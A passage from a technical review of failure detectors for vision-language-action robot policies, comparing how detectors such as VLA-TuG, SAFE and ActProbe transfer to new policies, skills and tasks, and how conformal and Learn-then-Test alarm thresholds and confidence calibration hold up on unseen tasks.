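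The researchers also set the alarm thresholds using separate rollouts of the unseen tasks, so these figures are probably optimistic for all six detectors. As in the SAFE experiments, OpenVLA's developers had fine-tuned the model on the LIBERO tasks that were new to the detectors.

### Moving a detector to another policy

A detector that reads a policy's internal features generally has to be retrained for a different policy, because the new policy's features have different meanings and often a different length. ReAP and Foresight use only images and planned actions, so engineers can apply them to a new policy without retraining. When Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on OpenVLA and tested it on π0, its balanced accuracy was 82%, compared with 87% when they trained it on π0 itself. When they trained it on π0 and tested it on OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% when they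 trained it on OpenVLA itself.

Foresight's results varied more. The first row of the next table comes from LIBERO, and the others from a real arm that put objects such as a banana and a toy lion into a basket. ACT is the small policy that introduced action chunks to robot imitation. The last column gives the AUROC for a detector trained and tested on the same policy.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC with the same policy |
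|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | OpenVLA | 0.64 | – |
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

In the test with OpenVLA, Foresight's balanced accuracy was 90% despite an AUROC of 0.64. A single fixed threshold could not produce both figures, because a balanced accuracy of 90% requires an AUROC of at least 0.80. Foresight's threshold changes during the rollout, while the AUROC uses only the highest score in each rollout. Failed LIBERO rollouts also last longer than successful ones, so with a changing threshold, Foresight may partly be detecting that the robot is taking too long.

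Detectors trained on π0.5 or SmolVLA worked on ACT about as well as one trained on ACT, but the detector trained on ACT was little better than guessing on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 can recover from mistakes. For example, if it misses the lion, it may pick up the banana and then come back for the lion, whereas ACT tends to fail after the first miss. A detector trained only on ACT would have few examples of such recoveries and might treat them as failures.

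## How well does detection hold up when the skill itself changes?

Failures at placing a vase probably resemble the failures at placing a cup that a detector was trained on, because both tasks use the same skill. But unscrewing a jar is a different skill, and it could go wrong in ways that don't appear in the detector's training rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this harder case by leaving whole skills out of a detector's training.

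### Training on what comes before the mistake

The VLA-TuG detector reads embeddings from the vision-language part of a policy. Each time the policy plans, the detector averages the embeddings for each of two cameras and for the instruction, then joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters reads these lists in sequence and outputs a failure score. It also classifies the failure as one of ten types and matches the robot's current action to a short text description.

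The design resembles SAFE-LSTM, but VLA-TuG doesn't train on what happens after a mistake. If a cup slips 12 seconds into a 20-second attempt, SAFE labels all 20 seconds "failure", including the time when the cup is already lying on the table. VLA-TuG labels the first 12 seconds "failure" and leaves out the rest. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that data from after a mistake only teaches a detector what past failures looked like, while data from before it contains signs that a mistake is coming.

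These labels require the time of each mistake. Google's Gemini, a vision-language model, estimated it from the videos for about one cent per failed rollout.

### Holding out tasks, combinations and skills

The main tests use 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks designed to test robustness. GR00T made 2,180 attempts at them and failed in 58%. The researchers divided the rollouts in three ways:

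- **New tasks:** they held out 43 tasks, whose skills and objects could still occur in the training tasks.
- **New combinations:** they held out 56 tasks made of familiar parts, such as a known skill and a known kind of object, in combinations that the detector had not seen.
- **New skills:** they held out each of eight skills in turn, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. Each skill covered between 9 and 59 tasks.

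The score is the average early detection rate over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%, so a perfect detector scores 100. A detector that raises alarms at random flags the same share of failures and successes, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate and averages 20% over this range. Some of its alarms come after the mistake and don't count, so it scores at most about 20.

In the next table, each cell gives the score on new rollouts of the training tasks, then on the held-out tasks.

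| Detector | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.9 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 47.0 | 67.8 / 39.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 64.6 / 40.4 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 62.5 / 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 59.3 / 42.3 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 56.8 / 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6 / 30.6 | 64.4 / 22.3 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.5 / 28.5 | 65.4 / 19.7 | 68.5 / 19.0 |
| STAC | 21.0 / 28.0 | 25.6 / 28.7 | 24.6 / 21.5 |
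| ActProbe | 12.6 / 22.7 | 11.9 / 13.9 | 20.3 / 13.6 |

On held-out skills, VLA-TuG caught 39% of failures in time on average, compared with 68% on familiar tasks. Random guessing scores 20%, so VLA-TuG kept about 40% of its advantage over chance, while SAFE-LSTM kept 24% and SAFE-MLP 10%. All three detectors therefore lost most of their advantage when the skill changed, though VLA-TuG still did clearly better than chance.

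In the skill test, Mahalanobis distance had the best score on familiar tasks but one of the worst on new skills, possibly because a new skill, like SAFE's unseen tasks, is far from both past successes and past failures. Late alarms also lower the score, so a score below 20 does not necessarily mean that failures looked safer than successes.

New combinations were no harder for VLA-TuG than new tasks, although the researchers expected them to be a larger shift. This may be because the two tests use different held-out tasks. All three repetitions of each test used the same held-out tasks, so the small spread between repetitions is weak evidence of how the scores would change with other tasks.

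The two detectors that use only the policy's actions did poorly even on familiar tasks. One likely reason is that the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of GR00T's failures, and a robot that smoothly picks up the wrong bowl shows no sign of trouble in its movements. ActProbe had done much better in its own tests, but those did not measure whether an alarm came before the mistake.

### A gain of up to 30%

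Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG improves early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. That gain is relative. On new skills, early detection rose from 30.1 to 39.0, which means VLA-TuG caught about nine more failures in every hundred.

VLA-TuG's reported gains are all relative to SAFE-LSTM, which was the best alternative on new skills but not in the other two tests. On new combinations, the reported gain is 14%, but SAFE-MLP scored 46.2, less than one point below VLA-TuG. On new tasks, SAFE-MLP scored two points higher than VLA-TuG. VLA-TuG therefore has a clear advantage only on new skills.

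Even there, the results varied between skills, with a standard deviation of 7.0 for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM. If the eight results for each detector were independent, the gap of 8.9 points would be a little over twice its standard error, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers give only the average over the eight skills, so we can't tell which skills were hardest.

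VLA-TuG's score on held-out tasks depended heavily on which steps of a failed rollout the researchers labelled "failure". The next table shows its scores when they changed only those labels.

| Steps labelled "failure" | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the mistake | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before the mistake | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
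| The whole rollout, as in SAFE | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before it and everything after | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

When trained with SAFE's labels instead of the new ones, VLA-TuG did about as well on new tasks but was close to chance on new skills. SAFE-LSTM scored 30.1 with the same kind of labels, so other differences between the two networks must matter. The researchers did not train SAFE-LSTM with the new labels, so it is unclear how much of VLA-TuG's lead comes from the labels.

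Leaving out the aftermath is also not enough by itself. The version in the second row does this too, but it treats everything before the last 2.4 seconds as normal, and it scored only 25.5 on new skills. The best labels train the detector to give a high score from the first step of a failed rollout, before anything has gone wrong. This rewards it for learning which scenes and instructions tend to lead to failure. Each score covers many tasks, so a detector could beat chance just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. The paper does not include scores within single tasks, which would show how much of the result comes from this.

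The two extra outputs did not help detection. Without them, VLA-TuG scored 43.6 on new skills, slightly higher than with them, but the difference was well within the spread between skills.

The output that predicts the kind of failure was also less accurate on new skills. With every kind of failure weighted equally, its top prediction was right 33.6% of the time on familiar tasks and 20.3% on new skills. Random guessing would score 14.3%. The correct kind was among its top three predictions for 56.3% of failures on new skills. Podolinsky and colleagues describe this as a 44% improvement over always predicting the three most common kinds, which scored 39.0%. But three random guesses would have scored 42.9%, which makes the improvement over chance 31%.

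### Eight tasks on a real arm

The researchers also fine-tuned GR00T on 510 demonstrations of eight tasks for a real arm, such as closing a drawer, flipping a basket upright and putting a mushroom on a plate. They recorded 399 rollouts, 254 of which failed, and left each task out of the detector's training in turn. Some tasks, such as flipping the basket, used a skill that no other task required, so this test partly covers new skills.

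| Detector | Familiar tasks | Held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 40.1 | 20.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.0 | 19.6 |

All four detectors did much worse than in simulation, and the best scored only about six points above random alarms on a held-out task. VLA-TuG's 0.7-point lead is negligible. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of every mistake one second later, SAFE-LSTM scored 26.8 and VLA-TuG 26.3. In the simulated test of new skills, VLA-TuG kept most of its lead even with a two-second shift.

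### From picking and placing to opening and closing

ActProbe's own tests in RoboCasa gave more encouraging results. Huang and colleagues sorted GR00T's tasks into five categories: picking and placing, turning appliances on or off, opening, closing, and making coffee. They trained ActProbe on one category and tested it on another, using its highest score in the first quarter of each rollout.

For each of the five target categories, the best source category was picking and placing, turning, or opening. The researchers suggest that these three involve finer and more varied movements, which expose the detector to more kinds of failure. A category with more tasks may also have supplied more training rollouts, which would have a similar effect.

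More training tasks also helped. In another experiment, the researchers trained ActProbe only on pick-and-place tasks, adding one at a time with 50 rollouts each, and tested it on five other tasks that together covered all the categories. A few training tasks were enough for good results, and with all of them the AUROC averaged 0.86 over GR00T and π0.5. The five test tasks may have been relatively easy, since ActProbe scored only 0.76 and 0.74 with these policies on unseen RoboCasa tasks in the main comparison. One of the five was also a pick-and-place task, so the average partly measures performance on a familiar skill.

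Giving ActProbe an instruction from the wrong category worsened its performance far more in some categories than in others. The table shows AUROC for detectors trained on the category in each row.

| Category | Right instruction | No instruction | Instruction from another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.725 | 0.612 | 0.592 |
| Turn | 0.813 | 0.775 | 0.709 |
| Open | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.491 |
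| Coffee | 0.823 | 0.628 | 0.400 |
| Close | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.649 |

On coffee tasks, the wrong instruction lowered the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.400, so successes tended to be rated as riskier than failures. In four of the five categories, the wrong instruction was worse than no instruction. ActProbe could therefore misjudge a new skill if it treats an unfamiliar instruction like a familiar one from a different kind of task. The experiment does not test this directly, because a robot with a new skill would still receive the right instruction.

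*VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) reports a geometric check that transferred well to a new category. Before π0.5 starts its next skill, the system predicts collisions by measuring how much the scene overlaps with a three-dimensional envelope of that skill. A version with five learned parameters and no drawer examples in its training data reached an AUROC of 0.912 on drawers. When the researchers removed the geometry, the AUROC for skills that followed an unseen previous skill fell to 0.499. The check may carry over because overlap means much the same for a drawer as for a bowl. However, it does not cover slips or missed grasps.

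### Has the policy learned the held-out skill?

The next table shows what each study reports about the policy's own training.

| Test | Left out of the detector's training | The policy's own training |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-X | one of eight skills | not reported; the same GR00T rollouts serve every test |
| VLA-TuG, real arm | one of eight tasks | demonstrations of all eight |
| ActProbe, RoboCasa | whole categories | trained on RoboCasa; no category reported as left out |
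| *SAFE*, real arm | three of 13 tasks | no demonstrations collected for the 13, but the skills may be familiar |

None of these tests deliberately left a skill out of both the policy's and the detector's training. In LIBERO-X, all eight skill tests split up the same set of rollouts, so leaving out a skill changed only what the detector had learned. GR00T must also have sometimes succeeded at each of the eight skills, because calculating a false-alarm rate requires successful rollouts.

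The same requirement makes it hard to test detection on a skill the policy never learned. If a robot can't unscrew a lid, every attempt will fail, so neither AUROC nor the early-detection score can be calculated. Researchers could still report how many of these failures the detector catches, along with its false-alarm rate on skills the robot does have. The failures might also be less erratic than those in current tests, which would make them harder to detect.

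### When engineers retrain the policy

Retraining a policy on another skill can also affect detectors for its old skills, because it changes the embeddings they read. Suppose the last layer of a policy turns an embedding e into an action We. Retraining could change the embedding to Re, where R is an invertible matrix, and the last layer to WR⁻¹. The new action is

WR⁻¹ · Re = We,

which is the same as before, but the detector now receives Re instead of e. If R swaps two numbers, the embedding (0.1, 0.9) becomes (0.9, 0.1). A detector that raises an alarm when the first number exceeds 0.5 would then interrupt attempts that are going as well as ever. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and probably changes embeddings less drastically, but a skill that still works is no guarantee that its detector does.

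Engineers usually avoid the problem by refitting the detector. For VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues wait until fine-tuning is done, run the policy on all of its fine-tuning data, and then calculate the averages and covariances of the embeddings. On a block-stacking task with π0.5, the run took about an hour and the statistics took another three minutes. This method requires the fine-tuning data to still be available. The results therefore apply to a detector fitted to the current policy, not to one fitted to an earlier version.

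When Huang and colleagues used ActProbe during reinforcement learning, they retrained it from scratch after every policy update, on up to 400 recent rollouts and a fixed set of 200 from the original policy. The fixed set ensured that the detector still had enough failures to learn from once the policy had improved. They did not test how well the original detector would work without retraining.

Computing time is a small obstacle for such detectors. VLA-TuG, for example, trains in about seven seconds on one graphics processor. Recording new rollouts and determining which ones failed is a larger obstacle.

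No published result appears to show how well an old detector works on the same task after the policy has learned another skill. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 robot arms. They fitted a small detector to ten runs of one task and set its threshold with five more. Then they switched to another task without giving the detector any signal of the change. Each task had its own fine-tuned version of the policy, so switching tasks also changed the policy's weights.

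The next table gives the AUROC within each task. The last column is for a detector that keeps learning after the switch.

| Policy | Fixed detector, before switch | Fixed detector, after switch | Updated detector, after switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.620 | 0.536 | 0.656 |

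After the switch, the fixed detector was little better than guessing on average. It did as well as before only with π0, where it had been weak from the start. SAFE-MLP, which the researchers also trained on the first task, had a higher AUROC before the switch, at 0.68, but fell to about 0.55 afterward.

In simulation, the researchers kept the policy's weights fixed and changed the lighting, objects, camera or wear on the robot. The fixed detector still scored between 0.66 and 0.78, which suggests that a new task with new weights hurts detection more than a change of conditions does. But the detectors in simulation had also trained on 140 rollouts instead of ten, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

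The experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the task from the effect of changing the policy's weights. Only two of the 40 switches changed the policy version but kept the same task, unclipping a cable. Both used MolmoAct 2, and Jadhav and colleagues do not report those two separately. In the other switches, the policy had been fine-tuned for the new task, so the task was new only to the detector.

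The updated detector learns from the outcome of each run. Its hidden layers stay as they were, and only the weights θ of its last layer change. After every run, a program chooses the θ that minimises

(squared prediction errors on the runs so far) + a · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the original last layer. The second term keeps the detector close to its original form while there are few outcomes to learn from. Older runs count slightly less than recent ones.

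Updating the detector helps only after the robot has made a number of attempts at the new task. In the first ten runs after a switch, the fixed and updated detectors both had an AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the updated one reached 0.71 and the fixed one 0.51. Updating also did better than starting again at the switch (0.613) or retraining every 20 runs on all past runs (0.625), so the old detector still contained useful information. On the first task, where nothing had changed, the updated detector did worse than the fixed one (0.56 versus 0.62).

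A detector can also use quantities that keep their meaning when the embeddings change. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied the robot's recent actions are, how well each action can be predicted from the one before, and how closely the actions match the changes the robot observes. If the robot freezes, its actions lose their variety. If it fails to grasp a cup but carries on as though holding it, its actions match the observed changes less closely.

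These quantities still come from the policy's embeddings, so engineers have to fit a new compression network for each policy. This requires recordings from the new policy, but not labels showing which attempts failed. The detector itself can stay the same. Yang and colleagues report that it carried over between different policies and from simulation to real robots, where it reached 70% accuracy.

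## Does an alarm threshold set on familiar tasks hold on new ones?

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many alarms if its threshold is wrong. Adding 0.1 to every score on a new task would leave the AUROC for that task unchanged, because the attempts would keep the same ranking, but a threshold set on old tasks would raise false alarms on more of the successful attempts. Conformal prediction, the usual way to set the threshold, limits false alarms only if scores from new successful attempts follow the same distribution as those used to set it, and a new task can change that distribution.

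### Ranking a new success among old ones

Split conformal prediction uses one set of rollouts to train the detector and another to set its threshold. In the simplest version, the engineer records the detector's highest score in each of n successful rollouts from the second set. The threshold depends only on these n scores, because a successful rollout causes a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold.

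Now suppose the robot completes one more successful rollout under the same conditions. If no two scores are equal, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of old and new scores. With the threshold at the kth smallest old score, the new one exceeds it only by taking one of the top n + 1 − k places. Therefore

chance of a false alarm = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1).

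To keep this chance at or below a target α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With 19 successful rollouts and a 10% target, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The new score exceeds the 18th smallest only if it ranks 19th or 20th among all 20 scores, including itself, which has a 10% chance.

With only eight successes, k would be 9, but there would be no ninth score, so the detector could never raise an alarm. The same limit applied in VLA-TuG's tests on a real arm, where each run had only 12 to 14 successes for setting the threshold, which rules out targets below about 7%.

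The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the detector. A detector that produced random scores would also meet the 10% false-alarm target, but it would catch only about 10% of failures. The 10% is also an average over the sets of 19 successes that the engineer might have recorded. For about 42% of these sets, the threshold has a long-run false-alarm rate above 10%.

### A threshold that moves with the task

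Like FAIL-Detect, *SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the task. The method is called functional conformal prediction:

threshold at time t = μ_t + q · w_t.

Here μ_t is the average score of successful rollouts at time t, and w_t reflects how much their scores vary at that time. For each successful rollout, a program calculates how far the score rises above μ_t at each time, in units of w_t, and keeps the largest value. This gives one number per rollout, as before, and q comes from the same ranking rule.

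Suppose successful rollouts score 0.2 on average during the approach, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.5 on average during the grasp, with a spread of 0.1. If q is 2, the threshold is 0.3 for the approach and 0.7 for the grasp. A score of 0.6 would then raise an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp.

### Where the proof stops working

The argument about ranks requires the old and new rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If someone shuffled the 20 highest scores, nobody should be able to pick out the new rollout's score better than by chance. Exchangeability is plausible if the robot repeats the same mix of tasks with the same policy. On a new task, scores may be systematically higher or lower, in which case the new rollout is not equally likely to have every rank.

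In an invented example, 19 successful cup rollouts each have a highest score, and these run from 0.22 to 0.58 in steps of 0.02. The threshold is set at the 18th smallest, 0.56. The robot then starts placing vases, and the unfamiliar shape raises every score.

| Rise in all scores | Successful vase rollouts above 0.56 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| 0.20 | 11 of 19 | 58% |
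| 0.35 | 19 of 19 | 100% |

Scores can also be lower on a new task. The robot would then raise few false alarms but miss more failures, which an engineer who checked only the false-alarm rate would not notice.

*SAFE* set its alarm thresholds on seen tasks and tested them on unseen ones in five combinations of policy and test environment. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two combinations, OpenVLA on LIBERO and π0 on SimplerEnv, but was too high in the other three. None of the other detectors tested in the paper met the target consistently either.

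Podolinsky and colleagues compared false-alarm rates on seen and unseen tasks in 14 runs of VLA-TuG on LIBERO-X, three with new tasks, three with new combinations and eight with new skills. With the single-threshold method and a 20% target, the average false-alarm rate was 19.2% on seen tasks and 37.2% on unseen ones. With a 30% target, the averages were 28.6% and 56.9%.

### Testing thresholds for misses as well

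Conformal prediction calibrated only on successes also gives no guarantee about missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore used Learn-then-Test, a statistical method that can bound several error rates at once. The engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early detection rate, and the method looks for thresholds that meet both with 90% confidence.

The program rejects each possible threshold unless the recorded rollouts provide strong evidence that it is acceptable. It calculates the probability of seeing as few false alarms as were recorded if the true false-alarm rate were exactly at the limit. It does the same for missed failures, and accepts the threshold if the larger of the two probabilities is small enough.

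Testing many thresholds increases the risk that one passes by chance. The researchers tested up to 181, starting from 40 places on the list and moving upwards from each until a threshold failed. They divided the permitted 10% risk of error equally among the 40 starts, so a threshold passed only if the probability for it was at most 0.25%. Of the thresholds that passed, they used the one with the most early detections. If none passed, the method gave no threshold.

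This standard of evidence is demanding. Suppose an engineer has 80 successes and 100 failures, and wants false alarms in at most 20% of successes and early detection of at least 35% of failures. By the binomial formula, a threshold passes only if it raises an alarm in at most six of the 80 successes, or 7.5%, and catches at least 50 of the 100 failures in time. If the false-alarm limit were 10%, the threshold could raise an alarm in at most one of the 80 successes.

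### Certified thresholds on unseen tasks

The next table shows how often the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed within the target. "Certified" means that Learn-then-Test gave a threshold, and the percentages for that method cover only the runs where it did. The other two methods always gave a threshold, so their percentages cover all 14 runs.

| False-alarm target | Early detection target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test | Single conformal threshold | Time-varying threshold |
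|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

For targets of 15% and above, 40–86% of certified runs met the false-alarm target. Podolinsky and colleagues compare this with "at most 21%" for the standard methods. That figure is correct for the single threshold, but the time-varying threshold reached 29% at one target. On unseen tasks, 57–90% of certified runs met the early detection target.

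These percentages come from different sets of runs. Learn-then-Test certified no threshold in four to seven of the 14 runs, possibly those in which the detector was weakest, while the conformal methods had to set one in every run. A fairer comparison would apply all three methods only to the runs in which Learn-then-Test certified a threshold. The researchers also chose each early detection target as the highest one that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs, so the number of runs without a certified threshold partly reflects that choice. Because repetitions of the same test held out the same tasks, the 14 runs contain only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

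Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage seems to come from its safety margin. On seen tasks, it met its false-alarm target in every certified run, while the single conformal threshold met its target in only 57–71% of runs. The conformal guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate, so individual runs can miss the target. Learn-then-Test has to keep the false-alarm rate well below its target to meet it with high confidence, which leaves room for scores to rise on a new task. A conformal threshold set for half the target rate gave almost the same results as Learn-then-Test.

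| Method and target | False alarms, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early detection, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Single conformal threshold, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Single conformal threshold, 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 50.7% |

An engineer could therefore get similar protection from conformal prediction by setting a stricter target than necessary. Learn-then-Test adds a guarantee about missed failures and returns no threshold when the data cannot support both targets. Both methods' guarantees require exchangeable rollouts, so neither covers unseen tasks.

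### How often is an alarm right?

*SAFE* describes an alarm at a target of α as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. The target limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, so a 10% target does not mean that 90% of alarms are right. The person responding to an alarm needs to know the share of alarms that are followed by failure, which also depends on how often the policy fails.

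Suppose a detector catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successes. If 50 of 100 attempts fail, it raises 30 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 75% of its alarms are right. If only 10 fail, it raises 6 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only 25% are right.

In general, if π is the share of attempts that fail,

share of alarms that are right = π · D / [π · D + (1 − π) · F],

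where D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Dividing the share of right alarms by the share of wrong ones gives a simpler rule: an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by D/F. In the example D/F is 3, so an alarm raises even odds to three to one, and odds of one to nine to three to nine.

Replacing D with 1 − D and F with 1 − F in the formula gives the failure rate among attempts without an alarm. That rate is a third (20 of 60) when half of all attempts fail, and about 5% (4 of 76) when a tenth fail.

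Alarms can be right less often on a new task, even though the robot fails more often there, if false alarms rise enough to outweigh the higher failure rate. With VLA-TuG's single threshold and a 20% target, 85.5% of alarms were right on seen tasks and 73.6% on unseen ones.

Learn-then-Test limits both error rates, so Podolinsky and colleagues could calculate a minimum share of correct alarms by putting the two targets into the formula. This minimum ranged from 58% to 71%. The actual share reached it in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70–100% of certified runs on unseen tasks.

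The value of this guarantee depends on how often the policy fails. On LIBERO-X it failed so often that an alarm in every rollout would have been right 58% of the time. When the targets for false alarms and early detection are both 15%, the guaranteed minimum share of correct alarms is also 58%, so the guarantee adds no information. With targets of 20% for false alarms and 35% for early detection, the minimum was 71%, but it would be only 16% if a tenth of attempts failed. An engineer therefore needs an estimate of the failure rate to interpret an alarm, and there may be none for a new task.

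### Adding altered scenes to the calibration set

If thresholds fail because the old rollouts are too uniform, engineers can record more varied ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) do this with contrast sets, which are small deliberate changes to familiar situations. They add objects or clutter to the scene, reword the instruction, or do both, and run the policy again. They then add these rollouts to the SAFE detector's training data, to the data used to set its threshold, or to both.

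To apply the second step to the vase example, suppose the engineer adds 19 successful rollouts from altered scenes, in which every score is 0.1 higher than in the cup rollouts. With 38 successes and a 10% target, the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.64, the 36th smallest score. The alarm then interrupts two of the 19 altered rollouts instead of six, but also misses failures whose scores peak between 0.56 and 0.64, even in familiar scenes.

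Rajaprakash and colleagues tested the method on altered LIBERO tasks and on a real robot arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and other changes. The table shows F1, averaged over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%. F1 is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

| Method | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
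| Alarm in every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Contrast sets for the threshold only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Contrast sets for training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Contrast sets for both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Contrast sets improved F1 in all four settings, but most of the gain came from training the detector on them. Using them only to set the threshold added 0.4 to 4 points. With π0 on the real arm, raising an alarm in every rollout would have given a higher F1 than any version of the detector, because more than half of the rollouts failed and F1 does not count successful rollouts with no alarm.

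The paper also reports an area under the curve, which rose in all four settings with contrast sets for both steps, for example from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0 on the real arm. These values are not comparable with the AUROCs of other detectors, because the researchers calculated them from the detection and false-alarm rates at a limited range of targets. By this measure, a detector that raises an alarm in every rollout scores 0 instead of 0.5.

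Contrast sets can also reduce the need for real recordings. A detector trained entirely in simulation, with its threshold set on real contrast sets, did better than one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real rollouts. But the method does not restore the conformal guarantee, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still fail when a change differs from those in the contrast sets.

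### Scores that are probabilities of success

A detector could predict the probability of success instead of a score on an arbitrary scale. The engineer could then choose a threshold based on how bad a failure is compared with an unnecessary interruption. For example, if a failure is ten times as bad, and an interruption always prevents it, the robot should stop when the probability of failure exceeds about 10%. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

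Zollo and Zemel studied calibration in four VLAs that output actions as tokens. For each rollout, they averaged the probabilities the policy gave its chosen tokens. They grouped rollouts with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. The average gap between the two is the expected calibration error.

The error in a policy's confidence was smallest around the middle of a task and tended to rise again towards the end, when the policy may still be confident after an irreversible mistake.

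Two simple corrections reduced calibration error. The first averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still acts on the original one. It reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The second builds on Platt scaling, which replaces a confidence c with σ(αc + β), where σ is the same function as in SAFE-MLP and α and β are fitted to past outcomes. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate α and β for each part of the action, such as the gripper command or the wrist rotation, because the errors of these parts differed by a factor of up to two. In some cases this reduced the calibration error by almost 20% compared with a single correction. All of these experiments used simulated tasks on which developers had fine-tuned the policies.

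*CalVLA* trains the policy further on successful and failed rollouts so that its token probabilities reflect outcomes. On the ten long LIBERO tasks, this raised the AUROC of OpenVLA's confidence from 0.45 to 0.73, but its success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

For flow-matching policies, which have no token probabilities, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often situations like the current one occurred in successful demonstrations. It gives each demonstrated frame a random list of +1s and −1s, each equally likely, and trains a small network to predict the list from the policy's embedding and the time step. If a situation occurred n times, the best prediction is the average of its n lists, and the expected square of each number in that average is 1/n. The squared length of the prediction is therefore large for rare situations and small for common ones. Platt scaling, fitted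 on rollouts with known outcomes, converts this squared length into a probability of success.

The next table compares methods for π0.5 on three sets of LIBERO tasks. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted chance of success. Lower is better in the first two columns.

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
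| Logistic regression on the policy's features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The best-calibrated method gives the same forecast for every attempt. If a policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, a constant forecast of 90% is perfectly calibrated, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also point out, but it doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a method can detect failures. The Brier score is more informative because it also rewards forecasts that separate successes from failures.

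VLAConf's AUROC of 0.876 may be too high. Huang, Gu and colleagues measured it halfway through each rollout, which was probably at a later time step in failures than in successes. A score that depends on the time step could therefore differ between the two because of timing alone.

On a real arm, the Brier scores were no better than those in the last column, which come from always predicting the robot's actual success rate on that task.

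| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses these success rates, which an engineer would not know in advance. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that VLAConf could predict which attempts at a task would fail.

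VLAConf also did well on altered versions of LIBERO, including one with changed tasks, but the researchers had refitted its Platt scaling on labelled rollouts from each version. On the changed tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 3.5% of attempts, so always predicting a 3.5% chance of success would have given a low Brier score of 0.034. The results do not show how accurate the probabilities would be on a new task without recorded outcomes.

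## Can a robot judge before it starts whether a skill will work?

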